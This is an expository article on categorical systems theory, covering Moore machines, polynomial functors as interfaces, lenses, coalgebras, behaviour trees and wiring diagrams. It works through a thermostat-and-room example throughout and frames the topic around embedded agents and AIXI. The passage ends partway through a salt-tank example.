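# Polynomial functors, lenses and categorical systems theory as models of agents

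## Agents, environments and open systems

Categorical systems theory is the branch of applied category theory that studies how systems combine to form larger ones. Category theory is an algebra for composing processes, either one after another or side by side. Since about 2013, a group of mathematicians has used it to describe animal populations, learning algorithms, controllers and players of games as systems that exchange signals with their surroundings. Much of this work relies on polynomial functors and lenses, which are two ways of representing two-way exchanges of signals.

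An agent is an open system. In the usual picture, it sends an action to its environment, the environment sends back an observation, and the cycle repeats. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who plays a video game and can only watch the screen and press buttons on the controller. For Alexei, the game is a function from sequences of button presses to pixels. The best-known mathematical version is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a model of an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce. It gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count more, and picks the action with the highest expected sum of rewards. AIXI is uncomputable, so it is not part of any environment it considers.

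An agent that is part of its world has no input and output channels that mark where it ends and the world begins, and it is too small to hold a complete model of that world. Its choice is also an event in the world, so it has no external function whose values it could compare for different actions.

### States, inputs and outputs

The state of a system is everything about its present condition that affects what it does next. In the simplest case, a closed system is a set S of states with a function S → S that sends each state to the next. Other closed systems change randomly, with a probability for each possible next state, or continuously, according to a differential equation. As Myers (2020) points out in *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)*, nothing outside a closed system affects how it changes. Closed systems therefore suit sciences that can isolate what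 they study, but they suit biology poorly, because a cell cut off from its surroundings dies.

An open system has inputs, which come from outside and affect how its state changes, and outputs, which are the part of its state that it shows to the outside. Myers takes a population of r rabbits that breed at rate α and fall to predators at rate β:

dr/dt = αr − βr.

No equation governs β, which is an input. A population of f foxes that breed at rate γ and die at rate δ has an equation of the same form, df/dt = γf − δf. Now let the rate at which foxes eat rabbits depend on the number of foxes, β = cf, and let the rate at which foxes breed depend on the number of rabbits, γ = kr, for constants c and k. Each population's output has become the other's input, and the two equations turn into

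dr/dt = αr − cfr and df/dt = krf − δf,

which is the Lotka–Volterra model of predator and prey. Once α and δ also have fixed values, the pair is a closed system.

Most of the theory is easier to follow in discrete steps, and there the basic open system is the Moore machine. It consists of three sets, S of states, I of inputs and O of outputs, and two functions:

- a readout r: S → O, which gives the output at each state;
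- an update u: S × I → S, which gives the next state for each pair of a state and an input.

The output depends only on the state, so an input can change the output only by changing the state, one step later. Given a starting state s₀ and inputs i₁, i₂, i₃, …, the state updates by the rule sₖ₊₁ = u(sₖ, iₖ₊₁), and the output at step k is r(sₖ). If I has only one element, the input carries no information and u amounts to a function S → S. If O also has only one element, the output carries no information either, and the system is closed.

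A system's outputs may not reveal its full state. In *Polynomial Functors*, Niu and Spivak (2023) describe a robot that moves about a plane. Its state includes a health value between 0 and 1, which halves whenever the robot moves to a place left of the vertical axis. When told to move a distance d, the robot moves only d times its health. It shows its location but not its health, so an observer could notice that it falls short of its orders but could not see the reason directly. The observer has only the robot's interface, Niu and Spivak's term for the outputs a machine can show together with the inputs it can receive.

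### A thermostat and a room

A thermostat coupled to a room is small enough to work out by hand. The room is cold, mild or hot. It warms by one step when the heater is on, unless it is already hot, and cools by one step when the heater is off, unless it is already cold. The room's input is the heater setting and its output is its temperature, which is also its whole state.

| Room now | Next, if the heater is on | Next, if the heater is off |
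|---|---|---|
| cold | mild | cold |
| mild | hot | cold |
| hot | hot | mild |

The thermostat has two states, on and off. Its input is the temperature and its output is its current state. It switches on when the temperature is cold, switches off when it is hot, and otherwise stays in the same state.

| Thermostat now | Next, if the room is cold | Next, if the room is mild | Next, if the room is hot |
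|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | off |
| off | on | off | off |

The thermostat needs its state in the middle column, where the input is mild. If it starts at off and receives the inputs cold, mild, hot, mild, its successive settings are off, on, on, off, off. The setting after mild is on the first time and off the second. A simpler device that switched on at cold and off at anything else would not need its previous setting. Niu and Spivak call such machines memoryless.

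The thermostat can stand for the agent and the room for the environment. Spivak's *Lenses* describes the general case with two sets of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, and four functions. The agent's state determines its action, and its next state depends on its present state and the observation. The environment's state determines the observation, and its next state depends on its present state and the action. The agent and environment are therefore two Moore machines, each taking the other's outputs as its inputs. Together they form a closed system whose state is a pair (a, e) of an agent state and an environment state, with one function that takes each pair to the next.

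For the room and the thermostat there are 3 × 2 = 6 joint states. Both machines update at the same moment, so each works from what the other shows now and not from what it is about to show. Starting from a cold room with the heater on, the pair runs

(cold, on) → (mild, on) → (hot, on) → (hot, off) → (mild, off) → (cold, off) → (cold, on),

and so on for ever, through all six joint states. The room spends two steps at each extreme, because the thermostat switches only in the step after the room has got there. The convention about timing matters. If the thermostat moved first and the room then responded to the new setting, the pair would settle into a cycle of four steps, and it would never again be in the state (hot, off).

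### What "compositional" means

The six-step cycle follows from the two transition tables and how the machines connect, so it can be found without observing the coupled pair. A result about systems is compositional when the result for a whole can be computed from the results for its parts and the way they are joined. The transition table of a whole can always be computed this way.

An observation of a whole system cannot always be computed from the same observation of its parts. Fong and Spivak (2018), in *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*, give an example with three points and links between some of them. The points could be people, and the links contacts through which an illness can spread. Suppose we observe only whether the first person is connected to the third. If one pattern of contacts links only the first and second person, and another links only the second and third, the answer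 is no for each pattern. The answer for the two patterns combined is yes, since the illness can pass through the second person. But if the first pattern is combined with a copy of itself, the answer is still no, so the answers for the parts do not determine the answer for the whole. Fong and Spivak call such surprises generative effects and attribute them to the detail that an observation discards. With the full list of links for each part, the combined list is easy to compute.

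Much of the theory therefore concerns what one must record about the parts. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, use the term "compositionality theorem" for any method that derives facts about a composite system from facts about its components and the process that connects them. They add that such a method often yields only some of the behaviours of the whole, and that the difference is then itself worth studying.

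### The category theory needed

A category consists of objects, arrows (also called morphisms) from one object to another, and a rule for composing two arrows when one ends where the next begins. For example, places in a town and the routes between them form a category, in which a route from home to the station and a route from the station to work compose to a route from home to work. Every object has an identity arrow, and composing with it changes nothing. In the town, this is the route that stays put. Composition is associative, so when composing three routes in a row, it doesn't matter which two are joined first. The category that matters most below is Set, whose objects are sets and whose arrows are functions.

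A functor maps the objects and arrows of one category to those of another, preserving identities and composition. Fong and Spivak explain it with a company database. The layout of the database is a small category, with an object for employees, an object for departments, and arrows such as "works in" and "has as manager". The data is a functor from that category to Set. It sends the employee object to the set {Alan, Ruth, Kris}, the department object to {Sales, IT}, and "works in" to the function that gives each person's department. The layout can also include a rule that the data must satisfy, for instance that following "has as manager" and then "works in" is the same as following "works in" directly. Ruth manages both Alan and herself, so if somebody moved her to IT and left Alan in Sales, Alan's department would differ from his manager's, and the data would no longer be a functor on that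 layout.

Later sections use functors from Set to Set, which build a new set from any given set. For example, one functor takes a set X to the set of pairs of its elements, and a function h to the function that applies h to both entries. If h takes each person to their home town, the new function takes (Ann, Bob) to the pair of their home towns.

A natural transformation from one functor to another gives, for each object, an arrow from the first functor's value at that object to the second's. These arrows must be compatible with every arrow of the original category. For example, taking the first entry is a natural transformation from the pairs functor to the functor that leaves every set unchanged. Taking Ann from (Ann, Bob) and looking up her town gives the same answer as looking up both towns and taking the first. Taking the alphabetically first entry is not natural. If Ann lives in York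 and Bob in Bath, picking a person and then looking up their town gives York, but looking up both towns and then picking one gives Bath. Roughly, a transformation is natural if it uses only the positions of elements in the structure, not what the elements are.

The last notion is the monoidal product, written ⊗, which puts things side by side. In Set, S ⊗ T is the set of pairs S × T, and two functions f and g side by side take (s, t) to (f(s), g(t)). A category with such a product also has a unit, which adds nothing when placed beside something else. In Set, the unit is a one-element set. Changing the grouping or order gives different pairs, but there is an obvious match between them, as there is between ((s, t), u) and (s, (t, u)). The product must also respect composition. If one cook chops and then fries while another washes and then boils, we can describe this as two cooks with two steps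 each or as two steps with two cooks each, and both descriptions must give the same result.

Side by side, the room and the thermostat form a single Moore machine with six states, which receives a setting and a temperature and outputs a temperature and a setting. The two are not yet connected, because connecting them is a separate operation on the interface of the combined machine. These two steps, first ⊗ and then a connection, recur through most of the theory. Functors are useful here because their defining equation, that F of a composite is the composite of the F's, has the form of a compositionality theorem. If F takes each system to some result about it, then by this equation the result for the whole follows from the results for the parts.

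### Who built the theory

Libkind and Myers credit the idea of treating systems as arrows in a category to Katis, Sabadini and Walters, who wrote in 1997. They also draw on the control theorist Jan Willems, who described systems by the variables they share, without dividing them into inputs and outputs. David Spivak's work on wiring patterns dates from 2013. The subject's bibliography on nLab, a wiki for category theorists, lists a 2016 preprint on dynamical systems by Patrick Schultz, Spivak and Christina Vasilakopoulou, David Jaz Myers's work from 2020 on, and a 2021 preprint on "categorical cybernetics", the study of controlled processes, by Matteo Capucci, Bruno Gavranović, Jules Hedges and Eigil Rischel. Lenses had already appeared in database theory and functional programming, and then in Hedges's work with Neil Ghani on economic games and in a treatment of supervised learning by Brendan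 Fong, Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras. The community is small but active. Niu and Spivak counted at least twelve of the fifty-nine talks at the 2022 applied category theory conference that referred to polynomial functors or their close relatives.

This mathematics is attractive for modelling embedded agents, which are part of the world they act in, because it treats agent and environment as the same kind of thing. A thermostat and a room, for example, are both Moore machines. Neither needs to be larger or more powerful than the other, and together they form another system. AIXI does not allow this. However, each Moore machine has sets of inputs and outputs that are fixed in advance, and Demski and Garrabrant list the lack of well-defined input and output channels first among the features that distinguish embedded agents. It is an open question whether the theory can drop this assumption, or loosen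 it enough to provide usable foundations for such agents.

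## Polynomial functors as interfaces

The thermostat can show two outputs and can receive three inputs at each one, so its interface is the polynomial 2y³. The room can show three temperatures and can receive two heater settings at each one, so its interface is 3y². The coefficient is the number of outputs, and the exponent is the number of inputs available at each output. These polynomials are also functors from Set to Set, and the algebra of polynomials, with some additions, describes ways of combining systems. The fullest account is the 488-page printed edition of *Polynomial Functors* (Niu and Spivak, 2025).

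### Positions and directions

For a set A, the functor y^A takes a set X to the set of functions from A to X. If A has two elements, such a function amounts to a pair of elements of X, so y² is the pairs functor from the previous section. A polynomial functor is a sum of functors of this form:

p = Σ y^(p[i]), with one term for each position i.

The elements of the set p[i] are the directions at i. An element of p(X) is a position i together with an element of X for each direction at i. For example, if X has two elements, 2y³ sends X to a set with 2 × 2³ = 16 elements. If X has one element, there is only one way to assign an element of X to each direction, which is why p(1) is the usual notation for the set of positions.

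When a polynomial functor is treated as an interface, each position is an output, and the directions at that position are the inputs the system accepts there. Computer scientists had already studied these functors as "containers", calling positions "shapes" and directions "positions". Spivak (2021) explains in *The Polynomial Abacus* that he changed the terms partly because, in a dynamical system, a position is a point and a direction is a vector.

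A Moore machine accepts the same inputs whatever its current output, so its interface is a monomial, a polynomial with a single term Oy^I, where O is the set of outputs and I is the set of inputs. LocalCharts' *Compositional Wizards* gives the example of an installation program that displays some text and two buttons at each step. Its interface is String·y², where String is the set of possible texts.

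When a polynomial has several terms, the inputs can depend on the output. Niu and Spivak's example is a coin jar that accepts a penny, a nickel, a dime or a quarter when its slot is open and nothing when it is closed, so its interface is y⁴ + 1. (The 1 is y⁰, a position without directions.) Spivak (2026), in *Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties*, describes the start of a session with a login server. The client can try to log in, which returns success or failure, or quit, which returns nothing, so the interface is y² + 1. Once a login succeeds, the client can send other messages, and a different polynomial becomes the interface. An ordinary polynomial interface never changes in this way, so the coin jar's interface is y⁴ + 1 whether the slot is open or closed.

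### Maps between interfaces

A map from p to q is a natural transformation, so it has a function p(X) → q(X) for every set X, but naturality cuts this down to something much smaller. An element of p(X) is a position i with an element of X attached to each direction, and a natural transformation cannot look at what those elements are. It can use only i to choose a position of q. It must then fill each direction at that position by copying the element attached to some direction at i. A map φ from p to q therefore consists of

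- a function forward, from the positions of p to the positions of q;
- for each position i of p, a function backward, from the directions of q at φ(i) to the directions of p at i.

Niu and Spivak prove that every choice of such functions gives exactly one natural transformation, with no further conditions, and they call it a dependent lens. For example, a map from the pairs functor y² to y has only one possible function on positions, and its backward function picks one of two directions. There are therefore two such maps, which take the first and second entries of a pair, while taking the alphabetically first entry is not a natural transformation.

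A map between interfaces carries outputs forward and inputs back. Niu and Spivak give the coin jar an owner who can be needy, greedy or content. The forward function maps needy and greedy to an open jar and content to a closed one. The backward function depends on the owner's position as well as the coin, so when a penny arrives, a needy owner spends it and a greedy owner asks for more. Some interfaces have no map to certain others. For example, there is none from the jar's interface, y⁴ + 1, to y⁴, because a coin could then arrive while the jar was closed, and the backward function would have no input to send it to.

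Between monomials, from Oy^I to Ry^B, the sets of directions do not vary, and the map reduces to a pair of functions:

get: O → R and put: O × B → I.

This is what functional programmers call a lens. Typically, get reads one field of a record, such as the town in an address, and put takes the old address and a new town and returns the updated address. Programmers often require lenses to obey laws, for instance that writing back the town just read changes nothing. Maps of polynomials need not obey these laws.

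There are 729 maps from the thermostat's interface 2y³ to the room's interface 3y². Each map sends the position "on" to one of three temperatures, and sends each of the two heater settings back to one of three temperature readings, which gives 3 × 3² = 27 choices. The position "off" also has 27 choices, so the total is 27 × 27. In the other direction there are (2 × 2³)³ = 4,096 maps.

One of the 729 maps sends "on" to hot and "off" to cold. Backward, at both positions, it turns the heater setting "on" into the reading cold and the setting "off" into the reading hot. Wrapped in this map, the thermostat behaves like a crude room. If the heater setting is on, the thermostat receives the reading cold and switches on, so at the next step the wrapper shows hot. If the setting is off, the wrapper shows cold at the next step. The wrapper never shows mild. Most of the other maps are less sensible,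 and some always show the same temperature.

### Four ways to combine interfaces

Addition and multiplication of polynomials each have a meaning in terms of interaction, as do two operations that school algebra mostly leaves out. The table applies all four to the thermostat and the room, and to two coin jars.

| Operation | Thermostat and room | Two coin jars |
|---|---|---|
| sum, p + q | 2y³ + 3y² | 2y⁴ + 2 |
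| product, p × q | 6y⁵ | y⁸ + 2y⁴ + 1 |
| parallel product, p ⊗ q | 6y⁶ | y¹⁶ + 3 |
| substitution, p ◁ q | 54y⁶ | y¹⁶ + 4y¹² + 6y⁸ + 4y⁴ + 2 |

A system with interface p + q gives an output of either p or q and accepts the inputs that go with that output, so p and q act as modes. For example, the coin jar's interface, y⁴ + 1, is the sum of an open jar, y⁴, and a closed one, 1.

A system whose interface is the product p × q shows an output of p and an output of q together but receives a single input, meant for one or the other. The exponents add because the sender chooses from either p's inputs or q's. A map into p × q is a map into p together with a map into q, so the product is the interface of one machine with two control panels, which a user operates one at a time.

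With the parallel product, the system also shows both outputs, but it receives an input for p and an input for q at every step, so the exponents multiply. The room and thermostat side by side have the interface 6y⁶, and connecting them requires a map out of that interface. If one coin jar is open and the other closed, the ordinary product still allows a coin in the open jar, but the parallel product allows none, because each step needs a coin for each jar. Three of the parallel product's four positions therefore have no directions. In general, if one of two systems combined this way stops accepting inputs, the other cannot move either.

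Substitution replaces the variable of one polynomial with another polynomial, so (p ◁ q)(X) = p(q(X)). It describes two successive rounds of interaction. A position of p ◁ q is an output of p together with a plan that assigns an output of q to each input that might come back. A direction is a pair of inputs, one for each round. For the thermostat's interface, 2y³ ◁ 2y³ = 16y⁹. The coefficient is 2 × 2³ because there are 2 settings to show now and 2³ ways to choose the next setting in response to the reading. The exponent is 3 × 3 because each round has 3 possible readings.

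Order matters in substitution, which Spivak illustrates with y² and y + 1. Suppose y² is a yes-or-no question and y + 1 is a choice between carrying on and stopping. In y² ◁ (y + 1) = y² + 2y + 1, the question comes first, and each of the four positions is a plan that specifies whether to carry on or stop after a yes and after a no. In the reverse order, (y + 1) ◁ y² = y² + 1 has only two positions: stopping at once, or carrying on to the question.

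### Systems as coalgebras

A system with interface p consists of a set S of states and a function S → p(S), which makes S a coalgebra of p. An element of p(S) is a position with a state attached to each direction, so the function assigns to each state an output and a next state for every input that the system accepts at that output. For the thermostat, S is {on, off}, and

- on goes to (on; cold ↦ on, mild ↦ on, hot ↦ off);
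- off goes to (off; cold ↦ on, mild ↦ off, hot ↦ off).

These two lines are the rows of its transition table. A coalgebra of y is a function S → S, which is a closed system.

A coalgebra S → p(S) is the same thing as a map of polynomials from Sy^S to p (Smithe 2022, *Open dynamical systems as coalgebras for polynomial functors*). The positions of Sy^S are the states, and the directions at each state are all the states that could come next. The forward part of the map is the readout and the backward part is the update, so every Moore machine is a lens. Composing this map with a map from p to q puts the system behind a different interface, q, as in the wrapped thermostat.

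A random system is a function S → p(P(S)), where P(S) is the set of probability distributions on S. The state still fixes the output, but each input leads to a distribution over next states. If the thermostat's relay sticks one time in ten, the state "on" and the reading "hot" lead to "off" with probability 0.9 and to "on" with probability 0.1. Smithe obtains the same systems by letting only the backward part of the map from Sy^S be random, so an output is random only because an earlier update was. His definition also allows continuous time, so a differential equation with inputs, like the one for the rabbits, is a system with a polynomial interface.

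### Behaviour trees

Each state of the thermostat has a behaviour tree. The root is labelled with the state's output and has one branch for each input, and each branch leads to the behaviour tree of the state that input produces. The tree is infinite and records what the thermostat would output after every possible sequence of inputs. *Spooling out syntax from behavior* (Topos Institute, 2023) calls it the system's "entire fate or character".

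For the interface 2y³, there are 2 possible trees if we keep only the root, 16 if we keep two levels and 2 × 16³ = 8,192 if we keep three. The full trees are the limit as we keep more levels. They form a coalgebra, since each tree has an output at its root and a next tree for each input. This coalgebra is terminal, meaning that every system with this interface has exactly one map from its states to the trees that respects outputs and updates.

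An experimenter outside the machine can only send inputs and read outputs, so every experiment follows a path up the tree. Two states with the same tree give the same readings in every experiment, even if the experimenter chooses each input based on earlier outputs. If two trees differ, they differ at some finite height, and a finite sequence of inputs reveals which of the two states the machine was in. One run cannot reveal a whole tree, though, because each input rules out the branches for the other inputs.

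The following thermostat has an unnecessary state. It has two off states, and when it is in one of them and the room is mild, it switches to the other.

| State | Shows | Next, if cold | Next, if mild | Next, if hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | on | off |
| off | off | on | off′ | off |
| off′ | off | on | off | off′ |

We can check that off and off′ have the same tree by pairing them with each other and every state with itself. Paired states have the same output, and the same input takes them to paired states again, so no sequence of inputs can distinguish them. The map to behaviour trees sends the three states to two trees, and merging off with off′ gives back the original thermostat.

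The trees are also the positions of a new polynomial, c_p, whose directions at each tree are that tree's nodes. Each node represents a finite run from the root, and another run can start where that one ends. This makes c_p a comonad, a functor with a rule for splitting one run into two successive runs. It is called the cofree comonad on p.

### Programs run against an environment

The free monad on p, written m_p, describes things that finish, such as programs and plans, but not thermostats. Its positions are decision trees built from the positions of p, and its directions are the leaves of those trees, which are the ways a run can end. The equation m_p ≅ y + p ◁ m_p defines the trees recursively. A program either has finished or produces an output and continues with another program that depends on the reply, and every run must end whatever the replies.

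One plan for heating a room through the thermostat's interface p = 2y³ is to keep the heater on until the reading is hot or four rounds have passed. This plan is a position of m_p. Without the four-round limit it would not be one, because it would run for ever in a room that never got hot. The room, starting cold, is a behaviour tree for the interface 3y². When the plan runs against this room, the readings are cold, mild and hot, and the plan stops after three rounds. If the heater is disconnected, the room stays cold and the plan stops after four.

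Libkind and Spivak (2024), in *Pattern Runs on Matter*, construct the general version, a map

m_p ⊗ c_q → m_(p ⊗ q),

which takes a program and a behaviour tree and follows both at once until the program ends. They call the program "pattern" and the behaviour "matter". To get a result, one adds a map from p ⊗ q to some simpler interface. If that interface is y, the result is a finite tree with one branch at each node, which carries no information except its height, the number of rounds. Katsumata, Rivas and Uustalu had already described such interactions in a more general setting. Libkind and Spivak add a concrete construction for polynomials and a proof that the interactions fit together as an action of the cofree comonads on the free monads.

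In a simple case, feeding a list of inputs to a Moore machine gives a list of outputs of the same length. In another case, the program is an interview with two possible questions: whether the person wants tea (yes or no) and which kind they like (green, black or herbal). A person is a machine that always has an answer ready for each question and takes the question asked as its input. There are six possible pairs of answers and two possible questions, so the machine's interface is 6y². The interview offers tea at most twice. Alice always declines, so her interview ends after two questions. Bob declines the first offer out of politeness and accepts the second, so he gets a third question, about the kind.

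Voting works the same way, with ballots as outputs and the voters' choices as replies. In an exhaustive run-off, each round eliminates the candidates with the fewest votes until one remains. Libkind and Spivak note that dividing the voters into districts can change the winner, so the district results do not determine the result for the whole electorate.

### What the formalism leaves out

Interfaces and coalgebras don't specify a system's purpose. Libkind and Spivak's model of tic-tac-toe illustrates this because it includes a player who learns. The positions are the boards and the directions are the legal moves. To let players move at random, they use a polynomial whose positions are lotteries, each a finite set of outcomes with probabilities, and whose directions are the outcomes. The learning player's state is a table of scores for every move on every board, and the player chooses moves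 at random according to their scores. It adds 1 to the score of every move it made in a game it won, and leaves the table unchanged after a loss or a tie.

The polynomials specify the boards, the moves and three labels for the result. The preference for winning comes only from the rule for updating scores, which Libkind and Spivak wrote by hand. A player that added 1 after every loss would be an equally valid system with the same interface, but its scores would favour moves that lead to losses.

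The same goes for the thermostat. With two states and the interface 2y³, there are 16 × 16 = 256 coalgebras, and the thermostat is one of them. Another turns the heater on when the room is hot and off when it is cold. If it starts in a cold room with the heater off, the room stays cold forever. We would call it broken, but that judgement depends on what we want from a thermostat. Adding a reward to each input, as AIXI does, would not settle whether it is broken, because the reward would be one more input and the machine could respond to it in any way, including by avoiding it.

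The coalgebra also doesn't include beliefs. When the room is mild, the thermostat's state depends on which extreme it last registered, so one could read "on" as the belief that the room is warming and "off" as the belief that it is cooling. The coalgebra contains the two states and their transitions but not this reading. In the three-state version, an observer could even assign different beliefs to off and off′, and no experiment at the interface could give evidence for or against the assignment.

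## Wiring diagrams for connecting systems

The thermostat and the room, placed side by side, have the joint interface 6y⁶, and neither affects the other. To connect them we need a wiring diagram, a drawing of boxes inside a larger box, with wires that show which outputs feed which inputs. Engineers have long drawn circuits this way, and *The operad of wiring diagrams* (Spivak, 2013) gave an algebra for such drawings. One of Spivak's motivations was Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which describes the mind as a society of agencies, each made of smaller agencies, the lowest of which are not intelligent.

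### Operads and their algebras

Because a wiring diagram can have any number of inner boxes, we model it as an operation in an operad rather than as an arrow in a category, which has a single source. An operad consists of objects, operations from a finite list of objects to one object, an identity operation on each object, and a composition rule. Given an operation ψ from Y₁, …, Yₙ to Z and an operation φᵢ into each Yᵢ, the rule gives one operation from all the sources of the φᵢ to Z. Composing with an identity changes nothing, and when operations nest three deep, it doesn't matter which layers we compose first. For example, sets form an operad in which an operation from X₁, …, Xₙ to Y is a function X₁ × … × Xₙ → Y.

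In the operad of wiring diagrams, the objects are interfaces, which we draw as empty boxes. An operation is a way to wire some inner boxes inside an outer one. To compose operations, we draw a diagram inside each inner box, join the wires that meet at its edge, and erase the edge. Spivak's slogan for this is "a wiring diagram of wiring diagrams is a wiring diagram".

An algebra of the operad assigns to each interface the set of systems that can fill a box with that interface, and to each diagram a function that takes one system for every inner box and returns a system for the outer box. These functions must agree with the composition of diagrams. In Spivak's main example, a box holds a relation between the values on its wires, with no distinction between inputs and outputs. A NAND gate, whose output is false only when both inputs are true, is such a relation. Joining its two input wires gives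 a NOT gate. The same diagram filled with an AND gate gives a gate that repeats its input.

### Series, parallel and feedback

Machines with inputs and outputs need directed wires. In *Algebras of Open Dynamical Systems on the Operad of Wiring Diagrams* (Vagner, Spivak and Lerman, 2014), each box has a finite set of input ports and a finite set of output ports, and each port is labelled with the kind of value it carries. Every input of an inner box takes its value from either an output of an inner box or an input of the outer box, and every output of the outer box takes its value from an output of an inner box. Every port must be connected, and an output cannot feed more than one port.

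In polynomial notation, a box is a monomial, and a diagram is a map from the parallel product of the inner boxes to the outer box. The forward part of the map gives what the outer box shows, and the backward part gives what each inner box receives. There are three basic connections:

- In parallel, the outer box is the parallel product of the inner boxes, and the map is the identity.
- In series, the outputs of By^A feed the inputs of Cy^B. The outer box is Cy^A, and the map sends (b, c) forward to c and (b, c, a) back to (a, b).
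- In feedback, a single machine with interface (B × C)y^(A × B) receives its own output b. The outer box is again Cy^A, and the map again sends (b, c) forward to c and (b, c, a) back to (a, b).

The formulas for series and feedback are the same because a series connection is feedback applied to two machines in parallel. Each Moore machine in a series adds a delay, so connecting two machines that each store and output their last input delays a signal by two steps. No Moore machine passes on its input in the same step, so none can serve as an identity for series connection, which makes it awkward to treat these machines as the arrows of a category.

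*Operads of Wiring Diagrams* (2015) gives finite presentations of operads of this kind. Each presentation consists of a finite list of basic diagrams that generate all the others and a finite list of equations between them. To define an algebra, one then only needs to say what the basic diagrams do and check that the equations hold.

### Nesting in either order

Suppose a burner sits between the thermostat and the room. It is either lit or unlit, and it follows the thermostat's setting one step late. We could first group the thermostat and the burner into one box, a heating system that receives temperatures and outputs whether the burner is lit, and then connect this box to the room. Or we could first group the burner and the room into one box, a heated room that receives settings and outputs temperatures, and then connect this box to the thermostat.

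Let t, b and r be the states of the thermostat, burner and room, and let T and R be the update functions of the thermostat and the room. The heating system takes (t, b) to (T(t, r), t) when it receives the temperature r. The heated room takes (b, r) to (t, R(r, b)) when it receives the setting t. When we add the missing machine, both routes give

(t, b, r) ↦ (T(t, r), t, R(r, b)).

If the room starts cold with the thermostat on and the burner lit, this system repeats a cycle of eight steps, spending three at the lowest temperature and three at the highest. The other four of its twelve states lead into the cycle.

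Vagner and colleagues prove the general result for systems of differential equations. To find what an inner box receives, we follow the wire back from its input, through the edges of any middle boxes, until it reaches an output of an inner box or an input of the outermost box. Erasing a middle box earlier or later doesn't change where the wire ends. For polynomials, the result holds because composition is associative, so wrapping a system in a map f and then in a map g is the same as wrapping it once in the composite of f and g.

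### The thermostat and the room as one map

A connection that cuts the thermostat and the room off from everything else is a map from 6y⁶ to y. Since y has one position, the forward part carries no information. The backward part assigns one of six joint inputs to each of the six joint outputs, so there are 6⁶ = 46,656 such maps. Spivak (2020) states in *Poly* that the number of maps from any polynomial to y is the product of the numbers of directions at its positions.

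Niu and Spivak prove that a map from p ⊗ q to y corresponds to a map from p to y for each output of q and a map from q to y for each output of p. For each of the three temperatures, there are 3² = 9 ways to choose what the thermostat receives at its two settings, which gives 9³ = 729 choices. For each of the two settings, there are 2³ = 8 ways to choose what the room receives at its three temperatures, which gives 8² = 64 choices. The product is again 46,656.

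Only one of these maps is a wiring diagram. Wires can carry, copy or drop a signal but cannot alter it, so, as Spivak notes in his 2026 paper, wiring diagrams correspond only to maps built from projections and diagonals. The thermostat needs a temperature, and the only one available is the room's. The room needs a setting, and the only one available is the thermostat's. The wiring diagram is therefore the map

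γ(setting, temperature) = (temperature, setting),

where the right-hand side lists what the thermostat receives and then what the room receives. The other maps do something to the signals on the way. One swaps hot and cold before the reading reaches the thermostat, and another passes on the true temperature only while the heater is off.

In Niu and Spivak's rule for the closed system, a joint state s goes to update(s, γ(return(s))), where "return" is their name for the readout. We read the outputs from the states, send them through γ, and use the result to update both machines.

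| Joint state now | Thermostat receives | Room receives | Next joint state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (cold, on) | cold | on | (mild, on) |
| (mild, on) | mild | on | (hot, on) |
| (hot, on) | hot | on | (hot, off) |
| (hot, off) | hot | off | (mild, off) |
| (mild, off) | mild | off | (cold, off) |
| (cold, off) | cold | off | (cold, on) |

This is the six-step cycle we found by hand. Every joint state appears exactly once in the last column, so the present state of the pair determines its past as well as its future. Neither machine has this property alone. With the heater on, a mild room and a hot room both become hot. After the reading "cold", the thermostat is on regardless of its previous setting. If we replace γ with the map that swaps hot and cold, the same two machines end up with the heater on in a hot room or off in a cold one, and stay there.

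The outer box can also have inputs and outputs. Suppose the room has a window and cools by one step whenever the window is open, whatever the heater does. The room's interface becomes 3y⁴, with a heater setting and a window position as its input. We connect the heater to the thermostat as before, let the window be controlled from outside, and make the temperature visible there too. The result has the interface 3y² and follows the diagram that Spivak draws in *Poly* for a controller and a plant, the device it controls. If the window stays open, the pair settles at (cold, on) from any starting state, and someone who sees only the temperature cannot tell that the heater is running all the time. The temperature goes both to the thermostat and to the outside, which polynomial maps allow. Under the stricter rules of Vagner and colleagues, the room would need two output ports that both show the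 temperature.

### Loops without a delay

Feedback always works for Moore machines because their outputs depend only on their states. At each step, the states determine all the outputs, the outputs determine all the inputs, and then the states change. If an output can depend on the input at the same step, this order no longer holds.

Suppose a thermostat without memory controls a metal plate, and both respond instantly. The plate is hot when the heater is on and cold when it is off, and the thermostat turns the heater on exactly when the plate is cold. No heater setting is consistent, because if the heater is on, the plate is hot, so the heater is off, and if the heater is off, the plate is cold, so the heater is on. If the thermostat instead turns the heater on exactly when the plate is hot, both settings are consistent, and the description doesn't determine which one occurs.

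In general, a solution to a loop like this is an x with f(x) = x. There are four functions from {on, off} to itself. The two constant functions have one solution each, the identity has two, and the function that swaps on and off has none.

A single delay anywhere in the loop removes the problem. If the plate takes one step to heat or cool, the ordinary thermostat switches on and off forever, much like the contact in an electric buzzer, and the reversed thermostat keeps its initial setting.

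We can describe a machine with immediate responses by a polynomial, but its output at each step is then a function from inputs to outputs. With two inputs and two outputs, the interface is 4y². A feedback connection would be a map from 4y² to y that sends each of the four functions to an input which that function leaves unchanged. No such map exists, because the function that swaps the two values changes both inputs.

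Vagner and colleagues exclude a similar case from the diagrams themselves by not allowing a wire to run straight from an input of the outer box to one of its outputs. If they did, a larger diagram could connect that output back to the input. Erasing the box in between would then leave a closed loop of wire with no machine on it, where any value could circulate, as with the reversed thermostat. They also prove that composing two diagrams that obey the rule gives another that obeys it.

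*The operad of temporal wiring diagrams* (Rupel and Spivak, 2013) models processes that turn streams of inputs into streams of outputs, and it gives the wires a length. Vagner and colleagues point out that these wires therefore carry state. In their own diagrams, wires pass values on instantly and only the boxes have states.

### Differential equations

The main example in Vagner and colleagues' paper is a textbook problem about two tanks of salt water. One holds 30 gallons, with Q₁ ounces of salt, and the other holds 20 gallons, with Q₂ ounces. Each tank on its own is an open system. Salt enters the large tank through two pipes at rates u₁ and v₁ and leaves at rate 0.1Q₁, so dQ₁/dt = −0.1Q₁ + u₁ + v₁. Salt enters the small tank at rates u₂ and v₂ and leaves through two pipes, at rate 0.075Q₂ to the large tank and 0.125Q₂ to the outside, so dQ₂/dt = −0.2Q₂ + u₂ + v₂.

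The outside world supplies u₁ = 1.5 and u₂ = 3 ounces per minute. The wires between the tanks set v₁ = 0.075Q₂ and v₂ = 0.1Q₁, so the equations become

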